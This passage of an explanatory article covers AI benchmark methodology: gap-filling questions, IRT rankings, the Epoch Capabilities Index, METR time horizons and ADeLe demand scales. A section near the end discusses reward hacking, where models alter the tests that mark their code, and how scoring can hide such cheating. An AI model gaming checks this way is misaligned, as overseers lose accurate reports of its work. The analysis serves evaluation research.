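1. It sets a target difficulty in the middle of the largest gap and picks the four existing questions closest to it.
2. A language model rewrites each of the four into four new versions, guided by examples of slightly easier and slightly harder questions.
3. A second model discards versions with a wrong answer key.
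4. The original 12 models attempt the rest. With their abilities held fixed, the results give each new question a difficulty on the existing scale.
5. The versions closest to the target become the starting point for another round, up to a maximum of eight.

At least three human experts then check the question that comes closest to the target difficulty. In one case, a problem about placing 6 black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard became one about 7 rooks on a 9 × 9 board. The target difficulty was 0.885, and the new question's difficulty was 0.886.

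Sun and colleagues added three questions to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 32.7%, close to the 35.1% that perfectly placed questions would have achieved. Rewriting randomly chosen questions without feedback on their difficulty reduced the width by 17.5%.

They also tested whether one extra question helps to detect an improvement. For each of three AIME sets, they fine-tuned a model so that it improved around one of the gaps, and compared 32 attempts at every question before and after. Average accuracy rose as follows (in percentage points):

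| Set | Original 30 questions | With the BenchFill question |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 0.10 | 2.42 |
| AIME25 | 1.04 | 3.73 |
| AIME26 | 0.21 | 3.43 |

The gain was statistically significant in all three sets with the extra question and in none without it, but that question accounts for nearly all of the gain. The averages imply that, out of 32 attempts at the extra question, the models solved it 23, 27 and 32 more times than before, while their results on the other 30 questions barely changed. On AIME26, the model went from never solving it to always solving it. Such a jump looks more like learning a particular kind of problem than a general improvement at one level of difficulty. The experiment confirms that a benchmark can miss a narrow improvement, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces improvements this narrow.

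### Averages over missing results

In the examples so far, every model has answered every question. In practice, developers often publish results on different sets of tasks, so the mix of difficulties varies from one model to the next. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, gives an example in IRT terms. A system with ability 2 is tested only on tasks of difficulty 1, and a system with ability −0.5 is tested only on tasks of difficulty −1.5. Each system's ability exceeds the difficulty of its tasks by 1, so both average about 73% despite the large difference in ability.

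Kang simulated ten systems and ten tasks under 150 combinations of difficulty range and share of missing results (up to 70%). The rank correlation between the ranking by simple average and the true ranking never fell below 0.77 when results were missing at random, but it fell as low as 0.24 when missingness depended on difficulty, so that some systems faced mainly easy tasks and others mainly hard ones. The correlation for IRT rankings stayed at or above 0.993 throughout, because IRT estimates how hard each system's tasks were from the results of the other systems that attempted them.

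In a separate simulation of security products, a third of the results were missing and the correlation for simple averages was 0.809. The second-best product dropped to fifth place because it had mostly faced sophisticated attacks.

The near-perfect result for IRT is weak evidence of how well it would work on real data, because Kang simulated the data from the same IRT model that he then fitted. Real results would almost certainly fit the model less well. The simple average's failure does not depend on that choice, because it comes from comparing systems that took different tests.

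### The case for a single number

In Kang's simulations, the simple average ranked the systems well when no results were missing, even when the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, because the stronger system had the better chance of success on every task. If model B's success curve is nowhere below model A's, B's average will be at least as high as A's on any shared mix of easy and hard questions. The mix can change the size of B's lead but can't reverse it.

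Some evidence suggests that models differ mainly in overall strength. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that the six scores on a well-known public leaderboard behaved like about 1.7 independent measures. That figure depends on which models are compared. If they range from very weak to very strong, all their scores will tend to rise together, which is little help in choosing between two good ones.

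A single number can also take difficulty into account. The research institute Ai2 proposes replacing accuracy with an IRT estimate of ability, in which questions that separate models poorly count for less. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, built it because models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark, which makes progress over several years hard to follow. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks. Its formula adds a slope to that of the Rasch model:

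expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability, its value on the index, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Results from models tested on several benchmarks put those benchmarks on a common scale, because if the same models do well on one and badly on another, the second must be harder. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

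Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so a simple average would have had the problem Kang describes.

The slope says how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

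| Capability | Expected score, WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score, ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same improvement from 140 to 150 on the index adds 20 points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. Someone looking only at the raw scores might conclude that a model had improved more than twice as much on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, so the index corrects for part of the mix of easy and hard questions that Sun and colleagues measured.

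The index also predicts results reasonably well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average. Capability explained 85% of the variation in a separate measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data.

### Limits of the index

Like the Rasch model, the index gives each model a single value, so it can't represent a model that is better than another at easy tasks but worse at hard ones, or better at programming but worse at images. Such differences appear only as errors in its predictions. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices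 for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show some of the differences between subjects but not those between difficulty levels.

The index also starts from the average score on each benchmark, so it can't show which questions a model failed. Ho and colleagues used averages because many benchmarks don't release results for individual questions. Using averages also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

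Small differences on the index may mean nothing. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with uncertainty intervals of about three points on either side. A high rank on the index also does not guarantee good work in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

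The argument for a single number is even weaker for safety-relevant behaviour. We can reasonably expect a more able model to do at least as well as a less able one at most levels of difficulty, but we have no similar reason to expect one model's misbehaviour rate to stay at or below another's at every level. The model in the earlier example had an overall misbehaviour rate of 4.8% on a mostly easy benchmark and 16.2% on a mostly hard one. Compared with a model that misbehaves on 10% of tasks at every level, it would look safer on the first benchmark and more dangerous on the second.

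## Software tasks sorted by how long they take a person

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a scale whose units mean nothing outside the index. METR, a research non-profit, measures difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. It tests AI models on a range of software tasks and estimates how each model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its estimated chance of success is 50%.

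METR last updated its measurements in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its previous tasks had become too easy for the strongest models. Since May, METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new set includes tasks that should take people far longer, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold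 each year.

Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that developers can train models on coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, but that checking is much harder for something like choosing a research direction. Two tasks that take a person the same amount of time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

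### From human times to a time horizon

METR times its tasks by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a slow attempt has less influence than in an ordinary average.

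Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits the following curve to the results:

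P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, b is the slope and log is the natural logarithm. This is the Rasch model with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and an added slope, so the chance of success is 50% when t equals h. For an 80% chance, the odds of success have to be 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

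Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. Since (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. The whole curve looks like this:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 3 hours | 70% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

These numbers are close to METR's March 2026 estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With the same 50% horizon and a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. The 50% horizon alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a task someone can safely hand over to a model.

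The formula also gives a 99% horizon, which is only about 20 seconds in the example. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

The slope shows how useful human time is as a difficulty variable. In the example, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. On METR's original tasks, the average factor was about 1.8. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the method to other benchmarks and left a benchmark out of the main analysis if this factor was below 1.28 for more than half of the models, because it considered the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

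When a model has a 50% chance of success at a given task length, its chance on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than human time must explain these differences, but the curve can't show what it is.

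The horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work unattended. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. Combining separate short tasks also doesn't make a long one. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

### Earlier versions

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 with 170 tasks, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31.

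Changing the tasks changed the horizons of models that had not changed themselves (in minutes):

| Model | March 2025 tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (a late 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The older model's horizon fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, so progress looked faster. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and less to new testing software.

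The result therefore depends on the choice of tasks even when they are sorted by difficulty. An aggregate score depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark includes, while the horizon depends on what kinds of task are available at each length. A model that is good at optimising code will look better at eight hours if most of the eight-hour tasks are about optimisation. METR's uncertainty intervals are meant to account for this, and they are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence to set an upper limit on its horizon.

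### How accurate the human times are

In March 2026 METR estimated how far the human times might be wrong. It compared different people's times on the same task, and compared advance estimates with the times people actually took. About 80% of individual times fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. If one person took 3 hours, the true length could easily be between 1 and 9 hours.

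Averaging reduces the error considerably. If the errors are independent, as METR assumes, the geometric mean of the times from four successful attempts is within a factor of about 1.6 of the task's true length 80% of the time. But most of the longest tasks have estimated times instead of measured ones, so the uncertainty is greatest at the task lengths where the strongest models' horizons fall.

Random errors in task times also bias the horizon. Suppose many tasks really take 8 hours, but errors make some look like 4-hour tasks and others like 16-hour ones. The tasks labelled as longest will then include many that are really shorter. A model that completes an 8-hour task labelled as 16 hours gets credit for 16, which inflates the 50% horizon of the strongest models. The 80% horizon tends to be too low, because some tasks labelled as short are really longer and cause failures that truly short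 tasks would not.

METR tried two corrections. When it treated every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15%. For the second, it added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to times with no error. That cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

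Counting only the people who succeeded can also make the recorded time for a hard task too short, because those who would have taken longest may give up or fail. METR says its model does not yet account for failed human attempts. Recording too short a time would tend to lower the horizon, so the human times contain errors in both directions.

### Results that hang on a few tasks

Failures on very short tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

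This happens because of the shape of the curve. A curve with a 50% horizon of 9 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours predicts about 99.7% success on one-minute tasks. Even occasional failures on such tasks worsen its fit considerably, so the best fit is a flatter curve that predicts more of them. A flatter curve also falls more slowly for long tasks, where the set has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, so it reaches 50% later. The short failures have the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, which almost doubled to over 2 hours without them.

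Failures on short tasks matter to anyone interested in reliability, but they can raise the 50% horizon. Plotting the observed success rate for each range of human completion time would show these failures directly.

Fitting other reasonable curves changes the estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. In METR's tests, the version that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks gave all models the same slope, which suggests that most of the apparent differences in slope between models are noise. If the slopes are the same, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so comparing models on both gives no more information than comparing them on one.

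The result for Claude Opus 4.6 also depended on a few public tasks. METR has published the instructions and solutions of 34 of the 228 tasks. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5 to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours and 59 minutes to 7 hours and 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from five long tasks in AI research. One of these involves training a small chatbot, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at it every time, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 never had.

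A model might do well on public tasks because it had seen the solutions in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorised answers in its own simple checks. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. On the private tasks alone, with the correction for errors in human times, the estimate was 5 hours and 20 minutes, less than half the headline figure.

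### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using 26 models' results on the 228 tasks. They used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, and modeled how that difficulty varies with human time using a flexible curve shared by all the models. They also allowed for groups of related tasks being unusually easy or hard.

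Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for the models, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside this range, the relationship was close to METR's straight line. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better than METR's line did.

Because of the flat stretch, raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes falls inside the flat stretch, so a slightly better model could have a much longer horizon. Bands of human time in this range would also be poor strata, because the models would do about equally well in all of them.

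Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that human time is a good overall guide to difficulty for AI. This partly answers Marcus's 2025 criticism in *The latest AI scaling graph*, which praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called measuring difficulty by human time a flawed premise. However, human time predicts difficulty unevenly, and it was already a weak guide within the range where many earlier models' horizons lay.

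### Whether failures build up within a task

One simple explanation for a falling success curve is that a model has some chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. If that chance were constant, a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks would complete a quarter of 24-hour ones. METR's curves usually fall more slowly than that, and the one in the worked example gives 40% at 24 hours. Some analysts have concluded that models become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

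Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve cannot support this conclusion, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are of a kind on which a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without a fatal mistake, and the other half are of a kind on which it has a 50% chance. The risk is constant within every task, but the overall results are as follows:

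| Human time | Overall success | Fall from the previous hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 36% | 16% |

The risk seems to fall because the successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easier kind.

Repeated attempts at the same task help distinguish the explanations. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 50% of the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, but only 25% of the time if it has a 50% chance on every attempt at every task. METR's data are closer to the first case. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at one task, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

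For five leading models in the original data, Zhao's test gives evidence against the risk of failure falling as a task goes on. In the January 2026 version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test assumes, among other things, that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer, which nobody can check with these data. Even if the assumptions hold, the results could mean either that the risk rises during a task or that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Zhao concludes that distinguishing between these explanations would require experiments in which models attempt the same task at several lengths.

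The time horizon shows the task length at which a model begins to fail often, but not when or why it goes wrong within a task.

### How realistic the tasks are

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists differences that METR described in 2025. A program can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes only when the model changes it. METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result because those tasks are closest to real software engineering.

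The 30% figure does not by itself show that messiness causes failure, because messier tasks may also be longer. To test this, an evaluator would have to compare messy and tidy tasks that take a person the same amount of time. METR does report that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It also says that an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can do 8 hours of a typical employee's work.

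Witkin also criticises the human times. METR recruited the testers largely through its employees' professional contacts and had about three successful attempts per task in the original study. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for success and speed. If slow work doubled every human time, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The criticism therefore applies more to the horizons than to their growth rate, unless the testers slowed down more on some lengths of task than on others.

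Companies have begun to publish results from real work, which give a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, but both horizons are far below a working week.

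In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of the gap arises because METR bases its times on people who are new to the project. It says that its 2-hour tasks resemble what a new employee or a contractor could do in 2 hours. Someone who already knows the code would be much faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate Naam cites. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- to fourfold gap, which could come from the messiness of real work, errors in the companies' estimates or the extrapolation.

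OpenAI's success rates also vary more by kind of work than by task length. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Success rates in the two length bands differed by only 11 percentage points. A manager deciding what to delegate would probably learn more from the kind of task than from its length, and most from a table that shows both.

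### Runs flagged for reward hacking

Some of a model's successes may come from reward hacking, in which it satisfies the automatic check without doing the task as intended. For example, it might alter the test that marks its code. Before calculating a horizon, METR uses language models and keywords to search the records of the attempts for reward hacking, and its staff also look for suspicious cases by hand. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change their scores. In January 2026, METR also removed or revised some tasks that were easy to hack.

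How much a changed score matters depends on the length of the task. Suppose that a model passes 80 of 100 attempts at 1-hour tasks and 50 of 100 at 16-hour tasks. Reviewers then find that 10 of the passes were hacks and count them as failures. METR's formula gives these horizons:

| Passes changed to failures | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 on the 16-hour tasks | 8.5 hours | 1 hour |
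| 10 on the 1-hour tasks | 16 hours | 10 minutes |

Counting the same number of hacks as failures almost halves the 50% horizon if they all occur on long tasks, but doesn't change it if they all occur on short ones. Real task sets contain tasks of many lengths, so the effects would be less clear-cut, but a horizon that counts hacks as successes could be far too high if models hack mainly on the longest tasks.

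Counting a hack as a failure is reasonable for measuring ability, since the model did not do the work, but it hides how often the model cheats, which matters for safety. An honest failure and a hack both score zero, so two models could have identical success curves even if one never cheats and the other cheats on every long task it can't solve.

METR does not appear to have published a rate of reward hacking by task length. It already has data on how long each task takes a person and a review of the suspicious attempts, so it could report the share of attempts that reviewers judged to be hacks in each range of task lengths. This would show whether reward hacking becomes more common as tasks get longer, which other researchers have so far studied through separate experiments.

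## Test questions graded on several kinds of demand

GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's tasks that take people about two hours and always failed on others. Tasks that take equally long can require different things, such as specialist knowledge or careful reasoning. A single measure of difficulty can't show which of these a model lacks.

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates each question separately on 18 kinds of demand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used it to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and to test 15 language models in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, 2026).

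One model can score very differently on benchmarks that are all supposed to test reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Someone could cite the GSM8K score as proof that the model can reason, or the OlymMATH Hard score as proof that it can't. The demand levels of the questions explain the differences. A typical GSM8K question needs level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 1 logical reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard questions need about level 4 of both and sometimes level 5. GPQA needs less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but far more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences.

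### How a question gets its levels

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as reading comprehension, logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two are atypicality, or how unusual a question is, and volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

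Atypicality matters because a model may have memorised a common question during training. Volume matters because ten simple additions need no more mathematical skill than one, but give the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets 95% of single additions right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

Levels run from 0 (no demand) to 5+. With each step up, about a tenth as many people could answer, so roughly one person in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. Using the same ratio for every scale is meant to make level 3 in logic comparable with level 3 in chemistry. But Zhou and colleagues applied it as a rule of thumb and left proper calibration to future work, so comparisons between scales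 are less reliable than comparisons within one.

Each scale has a written rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for it. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, used the rubrics to rate each question on each scale, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. These ratings are closest to task-based difficulty because they are based on the question rather than on anyone's success at answering it, so a model's failure on a question can't make it count as hard.

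In the supplement to their study, Zhou and colleagues give the full profile of a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine |
| 4 | Knowledge of natural sciences |
| 3 | Reading comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, volume |
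| 1 | Verbal expression, knowing the limits of one's knowledge |
| 0 | Learning and abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, knowledge of social sciences |

The profile shows that the question is very hard for anyone without medical training, and that a model that fails it is more likely to lack knowledge than mathematical skill. The average of the 18 levels is only 1.8, which alone would make the question look easy.

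### Whether people agree with the levels

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the study's authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. They measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before the discussion, and agreement between GPT-4o and their final ratings was 0.86. Researchers generally consider anything above 0.7 good.

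However, a rater can score high on the index despite frequent small disagreements with the consensus. On a six-level scale, a rater who was exactly one level off on every question would still score about 0.83. Random errors of that size would flatten the success curves, and a consistent tendency to rate one subject too high would shift every model's score on it. The raters were also the study's authors, so it is unclear whether people who did not help design the rubrics would apply them the same way.

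Some disagreements were much larger. The human raters decided that a question about the results of fertilisation needed no knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it level 4. They may have disagreed about whether the topic belongs to medicine or to biology, which has its own scale.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. This didn't depend on GPT-4o's own ratings. When DeepSeek-V3, a model from another company, rated the questions instead, GPT-4o was still the most predictable and the predictions were about as accurate overall.

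### From success curve to ability score

To draw a model's success curve for one kind of demand, Zhou and colleagues need questions on which that demand is the main obstacle. Few questions make only one demand, so at each level they keep the questions rated at that level on the chosen scale and no higher on any other. The medical question above counts only towards the curve for applied sciences, at level 5.

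They calculate the share of correct answers at each level from 1 to 5 and fit a smooth falling curve to the five points. The ability score is the area under this curve, which is usually close to the level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 questions met the condition, and Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3.

That ability score doesn't depend on how many questions there are at each level, so it avoids the main weakness of an aggregate score. Llama answered 62% of the 3,785 questions correctly. If an evaluator added 500 more copies of the 699 level 5 questions to the test, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability score.

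The score still depends on what else the questions demand besides the chosen ability. On the natural sciences curve, a level 2 question demands at most level 2 of anything else, but a level 5 question may also demand level 5 reasoning, which may explain part of the fall in success. The same model could score higher on a new set of level 5 questions that needed only knowledge. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how the demands correlate in the questions they use.

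Ability scores above 5 are also extrapolations. The strongest models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the data don't show where their success rate falls to 50%. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assume that success reaches zero at level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the observed points together. The most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, dates from December 2024 and already answered 84% of the questions correctly, so testing today's models would require many more questions at level 5 and above.

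Within the range that the questions cover, the profiles show differences that averages don't show. Llama-3.1-405B answered 68% of all the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B answered 70%, although Llama is almost 30 times as large. In general, larger models had higher scores for knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering, such as the DeepSeek one, had higher scores for quantitative and logical reasoning and for picking out relevant information. Someone choosing between these two models could use the profiles to pick Llama for recalling facts and the DeepSeek model for working through a problem.

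These models also seemed better at understanding other minds, but that result rests on only about 300 questions that made the demand at all.

### Predicting success on unseen questions

A profile can also help predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. The simplest method puts the model's ability and the question's demand on each scale into the Rasch formula, then combines the resulting probabilities. Suppose a model with an ability of 4 on every scale is given the medical question. The formula gives it a 27% chance on applied sciences, 50% on natural sciences and at least 73% on everything else. The geometric mean of all 18 probabilities is 81%, because the many easy demands largely offset the one that the model is likely to fail.

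Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this formula with an extra term for guessing, but its predicted probabilities were off by about 21 percentage points on average. A random forest, a standard statistical method that learns from examples which combinations of levels lead to failure, worked much better. They trained one for each of the 15 models, using the 19 numbers for each question and whether the model had answered it correctly.

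They compared it with three alternatives. One was a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the question, and another used a numerical summary of the question's words. The third used only GPT-4o's rating of the question's difficulty from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question that the tested model had answered correctly than to one that it had failed. Guessing would score 50%.

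| Prediction based on | Questions from familiar tasks | Questions from new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 19 demand numbers | 84% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 84% | 79% |
| Summary of the words | 81% | 74% |
| One difficulty rating | 73% | 70% |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand numbers ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned language model's predictions, but their probabilities were closer to the actual success rates. The average gap was about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the language model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training on the demand numbers took about 4 seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

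The hardest test was predicting results on whole benchmarks left out of the training. Predictions from the 19 demand numbers scored 75%, while both text-based methods lost much more accuracy. The cruder single difficulty rating did surprisingly well at 70%, so the advantage of using 19 numbers instead of one shrank from 11 percentage points on familiar tasks to about 5.

All these figures apply to questions with clear-cut answers. At the last stage of selection, Zhou and colleagues discarded about 12% of the questions, keeping only those for which two AI graders both judged GPT-4o's answer clearly right or both judged it clearly wrong.

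### Overlap between the scales

Some of the 19 numbers are largely redundant for prediction. With only the six most informative ones, the random forest scored 81% on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the harder test, it scored 74%, one point below its score with all 19. The levels also tend to rise together. For example, questions that demand a lot of learning and abstraction usually demand a lot of logical reasoning too, with a correlation above 0.8.

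Zhou and colleagues kept all the scales because two demands can be distinct even if current benchmarks rarely separate them. Keeping them all is reasonable, since the most informative scales also differed between model families. But when two demands nearly always rise together, an evaluator can't tell which one caused a failure without questions that are high on one and low on the other.

Existing benchmarks rarely provide such questions. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the questions in each of 20 benchmarks required a wide range of levels of the abilities the benchmark is meant to test, and only low levels of all others. None met both conditions. For example, the questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning varied mainly in how much knowledge of the applied and social sciences they required, so a model that reasoned well could still do badly on the harder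 ones because it lacked that knowledge.

Predictions based only on atypicality, volume and guessability, the three numbers that describe neither ability nor knowledge, scored 74% on familiar tasks, about the same as predictions from the single difficulty rating. They scored only 64% on new benchmarks, which suggests that they did well on familiar tasks partly because the three numbers reflect the style of particular benchmarks.

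### Wrong answers and abstentions

ADeLe counts each answer as a success or a failure. This is enough to measure ability, but it treats a wrong answer the same as an admission of not knowing, and the difference matters for safety. Suppose two models each answer 40% of the hardest questions correctly. The first says it doesn't know on 50% and is wrong on 10%, while the second always answers and is wrong on 60%. Their success curves would be identical at that difficulty level, but 20% of the answers the first model gives would be wrong, compared with 60% for the second.

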